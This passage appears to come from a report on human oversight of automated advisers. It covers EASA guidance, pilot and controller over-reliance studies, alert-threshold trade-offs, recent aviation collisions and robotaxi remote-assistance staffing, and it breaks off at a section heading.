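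These requirements are still guidance. EASA published draft specifications on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. EASA took comments on the June 2026 draft of the concept paper's third issue until 12 August. Its September 2026 summary describes explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that fits the safety and operational context. Applicants can use the 2024 objectives as a working list, but their wording will probably change.

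### Confidence and the edge of the operational domain

EASA expects the system to calculate a confidence level for each output and to monitor whether its inputs lie inside the operational domain. This monitoring covers both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs together. A strong crosswind, a wet runway and a failed engine may each be within range, even though the combination is very rare in the training data. EASA also wants the operator to learn of unsafe conditions in time to act, and to have a procedure for responding.

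A confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated, which means that it matches how often the system is right:

share of correct advice among all advice with stated confidence p = p

When a system shows 90% confidence, it should be right nine times in ten, but this average can hide poor performance in emergencies. Suppose a system shows 90% on 1,000 occasions, and is right in 874 of 950 routine cases (92%) and 26 of 50 abnormal cases (52%). With 900 correct answers, it is perfectly calibrated overall, yet its advice is wrong in almost half of the abnormal cases. Manufacturers should therefore report calibration separately for abnormal situations.

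Neither display would have revealed the problem in Hanover. The weather, runway and fuel figures were all ordinary, and a good model could have been highly confident about them, but traffic was never an input. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, and many still overlooked the traffic, so a general warning before the flight seems too weak. The designer could instead put a short line beside the recommendation, such as "Not considered: traffic, company preference", though the study did not test this.

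### Three designs for the same diversion

A designer could support the Hamburg decision in at least three ways. The entries are illustrations based on the case.

| Design | What the pilot sees | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with reasons | "Hanover: close to Hamburg, good ground connections, dry runway" | Quick to read | The reasons all support Hanover, so the pilot must think of Berlin unaided |
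| Ranked options | Hanover first, two others below, with the criteria each one meets | Alternatives stay in view | Berlin is missing from the list, and the pilot may look no further |
| Continuous support | All nearby airports throughout the flight, with possible problems marked; no recommendation | The pilot forms a plan before the closure and can evaluate any airport | More to read, and the marks can still steer the choice |

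With either of the first two designs, the pilot tends to start from an answer and look for reasons to reject it, whereas continuous support lets the pilot reason from the situation to a choice. DLR faces the same design question for its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), an assistant meant to advise airline crews in emergencies.

### The study with 32 pilots

Zhang and colleagues tested ranked options and continuous support, but did not test advice that offers only one recommendation. They recruited 32 pilots, only two of them captains, from four German airlines. The pilots' median age was 31, and their median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot worked alone in a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, with the adviser on a tablet beside it, and thought aloud while deciding. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions, and every pilot went through the same three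 emergencies in the same order.

In the first scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva and the software gave good advice. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this advice, because four pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred to stay in Europe. The last scenario was the Hamburg closure, in which the software made a plausible but poor recommendation.

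| Version | Before the emergency | After the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Table of airports, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three ranked airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both combined | Table with possible problems highlighted | Up to three ranked airports | 3 of 8 |

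The difference between six and one is statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test), although the confidence interval for the estimated sixfold risk runs from 0.9 to 39. The advantage of the combined version over recommendations alone is much less certain, because a gap of at least six to three in that direction would occur by chance about one time in six if the two versions were equally good. The study therefore gives fair evidence that recommendations increased over-reliance, but only weak evidence that continuous support reduces it.

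The pilots' reasoning gives that hint some support. Of the eight who had only recommendations, two thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves. But continuous support also misled pilots, because a colour can act as a recommendation even when the designer does not intend it. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots with the baseline version said its condition was not critical or did not mention it, while many of those with highlights found the red hard to ignore even though they knew the runway was fine.

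The AI's effect on decision time depended on the situation. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster on average with all three AI versions than with the baseline, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both, though the 85-second difference was only marginally significant. In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, which was also marginally significant. Several had already chosen Casablanca as their plan for anything urgent, so the software only confirmed it. Pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation first. After the Hamburg closure, when there was no time pressure, decision times did not differ between versions.

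Preparation helped less when something interrupted it. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had flown on. For Hamburg, they had prepared for the wrong problem, an urgent landing.

Thirty of the 32 pilots most valued having the information in one place, which even the baseline version gave them. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 did not. Every pilot accepted the highlights, although seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense.

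The study did not test crews of two, and a second pilot might well have mentioned the traffic. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, so the study did not measure reliance after months of use. The researchers deliberately always showed pilots good advice first, so the effect of the design cannot be separated from the trust the pilots had just built up. Pilots who asked also learned that Hanover was one of three airports the airline preferred, which gave them another reason to choose it. The researchers' plan for the medical emergency failed as well, because 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI. That left one case of poor advice. The adviser was a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a machine-learning system, though pilots would have found its workings about as hard to understand.

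### Advice in the controller's own style

Designers can also make advice easier to judge by making it resemble what the operator would have done. MAHALO, a European project, explored this with air traffic controllers, using a machine-learning system built to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft in cruise. *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that controllers were more open to systems that matched their preferred solutions and did not add to their workload. They were less keen to accept every proposal or to act on one before inspecting it. The article gives no number of participants and no measure of safety, so the result is only about acceptance.

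An adviser that a controller readily accepts can be a poor check on the controller's errors. Suppose a controller and an adviser each choose badly in 2 of every 100 conflicts. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 4 conflicts out of 10,000, and disagreement will expose nearly all their other errors. If the adviser has learned to copy the controller perfectly, both will be wrong in 200 out of 10,000. They will never disagree, so the controller will be comfortable with the adviser but will learn nothing from it.

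Matching advice to a controller's style is still useful, because many conflicts have several equally safe solutions and a controller can judge a familiar one faster. A sensible compromise is to test solutions for safety with a separate method that has not learned from that controller, then choose among the safe ones by the controller's style.

### Heat maps for controllers

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Control*, tested a picture as an explanation. Their participants at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse were 11 experts, mostly instructors with an average of 15 years' experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. The software resolved conflicts with a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, scores them, keeps mostly the best, alters and combines those, and repeats. The scores depended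 on how long any conflict lasted, route length and the number of instructions.

One display, the "black box", showed only the algorithm's chosen solution, with the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored. Green areas marked changes of course that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas marked those that did not. A controller could see whether a left turn would have worked as well as the proposed right turn. Everyone used both displays, in varied order, with a warm-up before each measured scenario.

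Mental workload, estimated from brain activity recorded with eight electrodes, was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), but the display accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and most of the rest came from differences between people. Participants were also more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048), but they did not think it improved their work more than the black box did (p = 0.62). Students rated the software higher than experts did on both questions, whichever display they saw.

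In interviews, the experts preferred the black box. They worried that the heat map would clutter the radar display and hide critical information, and many participants saw more use for the heat map in training and planning. Both groups thought it would help most if they could call it up when they needed it.

Cartocci and colleagues did not report whether controllers noticed bad solutions more often with the heat map, which is what matters for control. The lower workload could mean that the heat map made solutions easier to check, or that it made them look convincing enough for controllers to check less. Repeating the experiment with some deliberately poor solutions could show which explanation is right.

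### Why explanations often fail, and what has worked better

Showing operators the reasons for a piece of advice does not reliably help them notice when those reasons are bad, although this is the usual argument for explanations. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the research and found mixed results. In several studies, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and this included experts in the task. Many users do not think hard about an explanation and take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

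Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell that advice is wrong. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reports experiments with lay people on simple tasks. Participants over-relied on the AI more when decisions were hard, and more as they kept using it. Explanations that showed which features of the data had influenced the advice reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. To see that a reason is bad, a person needs to know roughly what a good one looks like, and on a hard decision they often do not. Pilots and controllers know far more about their work than these participants knew about their tasks, so the effect may be weaker for them. But explanations may still fail in the rare and confusing cases where an operator most needs to catch an error.

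An explanation also covers only what the software considered. If the software did not check whether Hanover had room, its reasons for choosing that airport could be clear, relevant and valid even though the airport was full.

Showing the system's confidence has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it, provided the confidence figures match how often it is right. Asking people to make their own decision before they see the recommendation, or making them wait for it, reduces over-reliance. Researchers call these two measures cognitive forcing. Users tend to dislike them and get no help from the AI while they are thinking.

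A designer can also use the AI for the difficult part of the task and leave the conclusion to the person. Zhang and colleagues describe a system for pathologists that marks regions of an image that might contain a tumour, without giving its own verdict. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the marked regions can be fairly sure that the rest is clear. An aviation equivalent would mark every airport with a possible problem and let the crew decide which problems matter. The red mark on Berlin's runway shows that the designer must choose the threshold carefully.

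The best choice depends on the time available. For the Hamburg closure, the tablet could ask the crew for their preferred airport before showing its own, which might take an extra minute. There would be no time for this if two aircraft were a minute from losing separation.

### Cross-checking and rejecting advice

Aviation uses a two-person rule, in which one person checks another's decision before it takes effect. EASA extends this idea to AI. When a procedure requires someone to validate a decision, the system must be able to ask the operator for a cross-check, provide the information early enough, and leave time to intervene. The operator must still know what is going on after the interruption. The request should use whichever sense is free. For example, an operator who is talking on the radio could get a visual message.

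The order in which the operator and the software give their answers matters as much as the timing. One pilot in the Hamburg study explained that a captain should not name a favourite airport first, because the first officer will probably agree and the crew will lose its second opinion. Software that always shows its answer first weakens the cross-check in the same way.

EASA also expects a Level 2 system to "process and act upon" a rejection, but leaves most of the details to the designer. After a pilot rejects Hanover, a useful adviser would rank the remaining airports again and leave Hanover off the list unless something important changes. The pilot could give a reason, such as "airport full", with one tap, so that rejecting stays nearly as easy as accepting. The software could then apply that reason to other airports likely to fill up.

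Pilots also need to be able to reject part of the advice. The tablet in the Hamburg study let them edit the criteria behind the recommendations, and a few relaxed a limit to see whether their favourite airport would appear. Those who succeeded took this as confirmation, although their own change had produced the result. One pilot could not get the software to recommend the airport and reconsidered, which was a better use of the function. A designer could show the rankings from before and after the change side by side.

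EASA also asks that, in complex situations, the system be able to recognise when the operator's plan is not the best one and argue for an improvement. This could help an operator who has fixed on one solution under stress, but it could also persuade a competent operator to abandon a good plan. In the heat-map study, proposals that differed from the controller's own sometimes led controllers, especially students, to doubt their solutions. It is safer for the system to state differences that the operator can check, such as "Berlin is 12 minutes closer" (an illustration), than to call the plan suboptimal.

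Giving people a reject button does not guarantee that they will use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, makes this point about automated decisions in general. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the EDPS's example of a Polish program that sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to override the program, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so. The EDPS also rejects the assumption that explainable AI is enough for effective oversight.

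### Assistants that talk

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can hold a conversation in everyday language. This suits a pilot whose eyes and hands are busy, because there is no menu to search or command to remember. But people tend to judge a system's ability by its fluency. EASA warns that human-like conversation can lead people to expect too much, and requires a system that uses natural speech to inform users of its capabilities and limitations.

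Listing an assistant's limits at start-up is unlikely to be enough, as the Hamburg pilots' briefing suggests. Suppose a pilot asks, "Can we get into Hanover?" The assistant checks the fuel and the runway and answers "Yes", which the pilot takes to mean that Hanover has room. EASA calls this kind of error misinterpretation, where the listener fills in a gap in a way the speaker did not intend. It distinguishes this from misunderstanding, where the listener does not grasp the literal message. A better answer would include the relevant limit: "Fuel and runway are sufficient. I have no information on traffic."

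EASA expects the system to acknowledge what the user wants, watch for signs that either side has misunderstood, such as repeated requests or an unexpected control input, and clear up the problem. The system should not interrupt other conversations unless it has something more urgent to report. It should also track how well the dialogue is going and be able to switch to fixed phrases like those pilots and controllers use by radio, which are harder to misinterpret but which users have to remember. If speech fails altogether, a mute button is not enough, and the information has to reach the operator another way.

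A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, whether or not that reason played a part in it. EASA's validity requirement therefore matters more for a language model's explanations than for a table of airports. One defence is to let the model interpret the question and phrase the answer, while the figures come directly from the flight systems and appear on a screen where the pilot can compare them.

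The rules for such assistants are still developing. EASA's 2024 paper covers only machine learning and deep learning, but mentions large language models as part of the agency's wider plans. EASA also put these models on the agenda of its AI conference in September 2026. There is even less evidence on how such assistants affect operators. The Hamburg study used a scoring formula and the heat-map study used a genetic algorithm, so neither measured how much a fluent voice adds to over-reliance. An experiment could give two groups of crews the same poor advice, one as a table and the other in conversation, and count how many crews in each group accept it.

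## Setting alerts that operators will believe

An alert reduces advice to a tone and a flashing label, and it often leaves the operator only seconds to respond. Operators learn from past alerts whether the next one deserves attention. Designers shape that experience when they set the threshold for a warning.

### Choosing the threshold

Warning software calculates a measure of danger for each encounter, such as how close two aircraft will pass, and sounds an alert when the measure crosses a set threshold. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous encounters that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless encounters that trigger one. A looser threshold raises both. Warning earlier also raises the false alarm rate, because many aircraft that seem to be converging will turn or level off as planned within two minutes.

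A missed danger usually costs far more than a false alert. If it costs 1,000 times as much, a designer who weighs each encounter separately should sound the alert whenever

probability of danger > cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a missed danger) = 1 ÷ 1,001

That means warning of a danger even when the chance that it is real is only about one in a thousand.

Now suppose the software screens 1,000,000 encounters, of which 100 are dangerous. (The figures in this example are illustrations.) It catches 99% of the dangerous ones and has a false alarm rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. But the 999,900 harmless encounters produce 9,999 false alerts, against 99 true ones:

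share of alerts that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, and detecting every dangerous encounter would barely change that. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

A designer can lower the false alarm rate with a better detector or a stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold misses more dangers. In the textbook model of signal detection, readings from harmless and dangerous encounters follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under that model, the same detector would catch only about 82 of the 100 dangerous encounters at a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

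| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Share real | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (1% false alarms) | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 1 |
| Strict (0.01% false alarms) | 82 | 100 | 45% | 18 |

If a false alert counts as one penalty point and a missed danger as 1,000, the loose threshold totals about 11,000 points and the strict one about 18,100. The loose threshold is better as long as operators act on every real alert. If the number of false alerts leads them to ignore eight of the 99 real ones, the strict threshold is better. The right setting therefore depends on how much false alerts reduce operators' response to real ones.

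### What operators do when most alerts are false

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which here means assuming all is well when it is silent. According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, false alarms should reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect), and missed dangers should reduce reliance. Earlier experiments tended to support both predictions.

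Records from working controllers are harder to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 American facilities. These alerts warn that two aircraft are about to come too close. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en-route airspace and 44% of those around airports. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft come closer than the rules allow, so the lack of response may not be a cry-wolf effect. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time.

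Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of the conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which are correct by the software's rules but give the controller no useful information. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, a 2008 follow-up by the same team (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai), put the figures at 62% en route and 44% around airports, the same as the shares of alerts that got no response. Adding the alerts that sounded after the controller had already acted gives the higher estimate. The two estimates therefore seem to differ mainly in whether they count alerts that confirm what a controller already knows as nuisance alerts.

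Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for the cry-wolf effect using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these, 47% were false. Where false alerts were more common, controllers were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond late, and aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert.

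This is good evidence against the idea that false alerts always dull the response, but five facilities is a small sample for such a comparison, and a system that is wrong half the time is much better than one that is wrong 99 times in 100. The controllers were also watching the traffic themselves, so they probably already knew about the danger in many cases. An operator who relies on the alert to learn of the danger does not have this protection.

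Some systems do come close to 99 false alerts in 100. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of the 315 alerts to be false, and mismatched position data from different sensors was one cause. The paper warns that controllers may also start to disregard other alarms that share the same sound. In 2022 two light aircraft collided at North Las Vegas Airport, killing four people. The controller on duty described the frequent alerts there as "white noise", according to AOPA's *NTSB: Wrong-runway lineup probable cause of midair*.

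### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies about 90 seconds before the collision. He was using visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it.

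The alert's timing comes from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Most of the radio exchange comes from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the analysis that the agency's chair gave to Congress.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 120 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet; they report it in sight, and he approves visual separation |
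| 26 | The conflict alert starts, with a tone, a flashing "CA" beside both aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list of conflicts |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 17 | He tells them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone key and blocks the words "pass behind that" |
| Shortly after | The crew report an aircraft in sight and ask for visual separation, which he approves again |
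| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet while the controller is talking to another airplane |

Three algorithms could trigger the alert. Some predicted flight paths and others used the aircraft's current positions, but the alert looked and sounded the same in every case. Controllers at the airport told investigators that they heard alerts often, including for aircraft on diverging paths. The NTSB found five separate alerts in the 18 minutes before the accident. The tones were audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the 30 minutes before the accident.

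The controller responded to the alert in about six seconds, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and he recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan. FAA procedures call for a safety alert that gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction such as to turn or climb "immediately". He asked a question instead, and the helicopter crew, unaware of the danger, said they had the traffic in sight. Homendy reports that the NTSB concluded a standard safety alert to either crew could have let them avert the collision. A question takes less thought than a full safety alert, which matters to a controller under that much pressure.

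The NTSB concluded that clearer cues about severity would reduce controllers' mental load and probably speed up their response to the most critical conflicts. It did not establish that earlier alerts had made this controller less responsive, and Wilson's (2026) presentation to the agency's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, lists desensitization only as "a concern". The probable cause lay mostly outside the alert system. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists first the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to act on earlier warnings, and too much reliance on visual separation.

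Severity cues could still have saved time. In the head-on example earlier, the steps from noticing the advice to starting a turn took 35 seconds, including 10 to check it, but the tower alert left 26 seconds for all of this. A controller who could trust an alert to mean immediate danger could skip most of the check.

### The silent alarm at LaGuardia

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway, killing both pilots. The controller had cleared the truck to cross when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground. In its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the NTSB does not give a cause, but it reports that ASDE-X, the airport's system for tracking aircraft and vehicles on the ground and warning controllers of conflicts, gave no warning.

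The truck was one of seven emergency vehicles waiting close together. None had a transponder, which identifies a vehicle and helps the system track it. Their radar returns merged and separated, and the display showed two targets instead of seven. The system could not establish reliable tracks, so it did not predict a collision.

A second warning, a set of red lights in the taxiway that ASDE-X also controls, did work. The lights come on when an aircraft is approaching the runway. They were lit while the truck was waiting and stayed lit until about three seconds before the collision, when they went out by design because the jet was about to pass. The firefighters therefore faced red lights that contradicted the tower's permission. About 12 seconds before the collision, the controller told the truck to stop, but a firefighter who heard "stop stop stop" did not at first know whom the call was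 for.

Better data would have addressed the missing alert more directly than a new threshold. In San Diego in August 2023, a similar system alerted a distracted controller in time for a private jet to abort its landing and avoid a Southwest Airlines plane (AP, 2025). The FAA had recommended transponders for emergency vehicles in May 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. After the LaGuardia collision, the FAA committed $16.5 million, or at most about $8,700 a vehicle, to fit transponders to 1,900 vehicles at 44 airports and to cover 220 more airports with similar systems (ABC7 New York, *FAA to add transponders to all airport vehicles*, 2026).

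### What the remedies cost

Graded alerts become more conspicuous as a conflict becomes more urgent. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended them in 2007, as did the NTSB after the Reagan collision. An FAA manager told the NTSB that improved tower software could vary an alert's colour or tone according to the algorithm that triggered it. That would be a fairly modest change, though controllers would need training. But the algorithm is only a rough guide to severity, because two aircraft can be close together and already moving apart.

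Grading alerts by urgency also splits the false alerts between levels without removing them. Suppose the strict threshold in the table triggers an urgent alert and the loose one a quiet alert. About 45% of the urgent alerts would be real, but the quiet alerts would include another 17 real dangers among 9,899 false alerts.

Sending alerts straight to the vehicle saves the time a controller needs to notice, decide and speak. ADS-B In equipment receives other aircraft's positions and can show them to the crew and sound a warning. In *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, Shepardson (2026) reports Homendy saying that it could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the Reagan collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. These figures come from simulations, but even 48 seconds is 22 more than the tower had.

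A very large number of aircraft would need the equipment, and the FAA has not agreed to require it. Receivers also work best when other aircraft broadcast their positions, which the armed forces do not always want to do. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting, partly because of an equipment failure and partly because its crew had permission not to, according to AviationPros' *Army Findings Inject Urgency Into Air Safety Bill Talks*. In November 2026, a US National Academies review proposed a narrower first step, giving priority to aircraft without collision avoidance systems, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). Crews would also need a rule for alerts that contradict the controller, as they did with TCAS after Überlingen.

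Suppression rules are cheap, but they can silence an alert that an operator needs. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a "snooze" function, in which a suppressed alert returns if further criteria are met. This is safer than a permanent mute or a setting somebody must remember to restore, such as the depth alarm on the Royal Majesty. Muting alerts once a pilot reports traffic in sight would remove many that controllers find useless, but it would also have muted the one before the collision near Reagan National Airport. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems already suppress alerts below certain altitudes, and the NTSB wants the FAA to study whether those limits can be safely lowered.

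Changing how traffic moves can also make alerts more believable. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so aircraft could legally pass close enough to trigger an alert. In May 2026 the FAA said it had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports and now required set distances. This should make routine close passes rarer but also reduce capacity somewhat.

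Machine-learned prediction could improve the detector. A program trained on past flights might learn that aircraft on a certain route nearly always turn before they reach another stream of traffic, and so avoid a false alert that a straight-line forecast would produce. But the recorded flight paths also reflect controllers' interventions. If a controller turned an aircraft away from a collision, the recording shows two aircraft passing safely, and a program trained without the controller's instructions could learn that such encounters are harmless.

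Proving that such a program works may cost more than building it. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 99%, a manufacturer needs about 300 dangerous encounters with no misses. At 100 dangerous encounters per million, that means recording about three million encounters. Simulated encounters can make up a shortfall only if they resemble the rare cases that will occur in service.

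## Supervising automated vehicles, trains and ships from a distance

An operator who supervises a vehicle from a control room sees only what its cameras and sensors send over a data link. The operator cannot feel the vehicle brake, and may have a few seconds to understand a street they have never seen. Controllers in remote airport towers face a similar problem, but they know the airport. A remote operator's needs depend on whether they drive, give advice or keep watch.

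### Driving, assisting and monitoring

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a communications link. In remote assistance, the vehicle sends a request, a person responds, and the vehicle's software acts on the response or rejects it. In monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles and steps in without waiting for a request. People use "teleoperation" loosely for any of these, so a manufacturer should state which one it means.

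| Role | Connection delay | View | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | A fraction of a second at every moment | Continuous video, wide enough to judge distance and speed | Steering, brakes and speed |
| Remote assistance | Seconds, if the vehicle stays safe while it waits | Enough to answer the question, including what happened just before | To answer; the software carries out the manoeuvre |
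| Monitoring | Short enough to stop the vehicle before it does harm | Every vehicle, all the time | To stop the vehicle or take it over unasked |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 4 metres in that time. The companies' average one-way delays ran from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and a remote driver must wait for the picture to arrive and the command to go back. With 250 milliseconds each way, the car travels nearly 7 metres on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

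Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, rules out remote driving. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company's remote staff can only advise, and a truck must stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. In its own letter to the senator, Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, but the operator can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less and cannot exceed 10. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 its staff had used it only in training. The low speeds are sensible, because a vehicle moving at 10 miles an hour travels about 2 metres during a half-second delay.

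For remote assistance, the connection delay matters less than the time a person takes to answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, while a full answer takes seconds. The software keeps driving while it waits and often resolves the question before the agent replies.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

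Suppose each vehicle needs 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes. (The figures in this part are illustrations.) One person can serve at most 40 vehicles, because 40 requests of 30 seconds fill the whole 20 minutes. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the idea in 2003, and its usual form is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it. Here the neglect time is 1,170 seconds and the interaction time is 30 seconds, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is 1,170 ÷ 30 + 1 = 40.

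The formula assumes that the operator is never idle and that no vehicle waits. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied people controlling several drones, added waiting time to the interaction time, including the time a vehicle spends in the queue and the time an operator takes to understand its situation. If an operator needs 30 seconds to make sense of the street before giving a 30-second answer, the fan-out falls from 40 to 20.

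Requests also bunch together by chance. If the gaps between requests and the length of each answer vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives these results for one person:

| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average wait before help starts | Last vehicle's answer if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 24 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 72% | 58 seconds | 15 minutes |
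| 40 | 90% | 2 minutes 18 seconds | 20 minutes |

A team that shares one queue can shorten the average wait, because each vehicle gets the first free person. Sharing does not change the figures in the last column, because ten people need 20 minutes to answer simultaneous requests from 400 vehicles, the same time one person needs for 40.

Vehicles ask at the same time when their requests have the same cause, such as a power cut, a network fault, a faulty software update or a snowstorm. The operating organisation should therefore set its staffing by the largest shared event it is willing to operate through:

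staff needed = vehicles affected × time per answer ÷ longest acceptable wait

In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, the average load keeps 25 people busy, and a cautious manager might put 35 on duty. If a power cut causes 300 vehicles to request help at once, and none may block a road for more than two minutes, the company needs 75 people. If confusion in the streets also means each answer takes two minutes, it needs 300 people, and with only 35 the last vehicle would get its answer after 17 minutes.

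Companies will not keep 300 people on duty for a rare evening, so they have to reduce either the number of questions or the size of the fleet. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre. Cutting the fleet helps only if the vehicles can leave the road without remote help.

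### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests came in a spike. The backlog delayed answers and sometimes added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in waves.

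The delays also affected emergency services. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars obstructed them, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for first responders. The same event that stranded the cars therefore also delayed help for firefighters who needed them moved. An emergency line should have its own staff, who do not also handle routine requests from the vehicles.

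Emergencies also take much longer than routine questions. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan phoned 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A few such calls can leave a small team with noticeably fewer people to answer other requests.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account that most cars were behaving as designed. Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might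 therefore have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if each agent handles one car as a separate case.

In February 2026 Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The actual load per agent is lower because some vehicles are always parked or charging. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, and all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large an event Waymo's team could handle.

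Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This prevents requests to staff and is probably much cheaper than a larger team. It also removes some human checks, and Waymo has not published how often those checks changed what a car did. As a compromise, one person could confirm that a district has lost power, and the software could apply that answer to every car there.

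### A wrong answer in Austin

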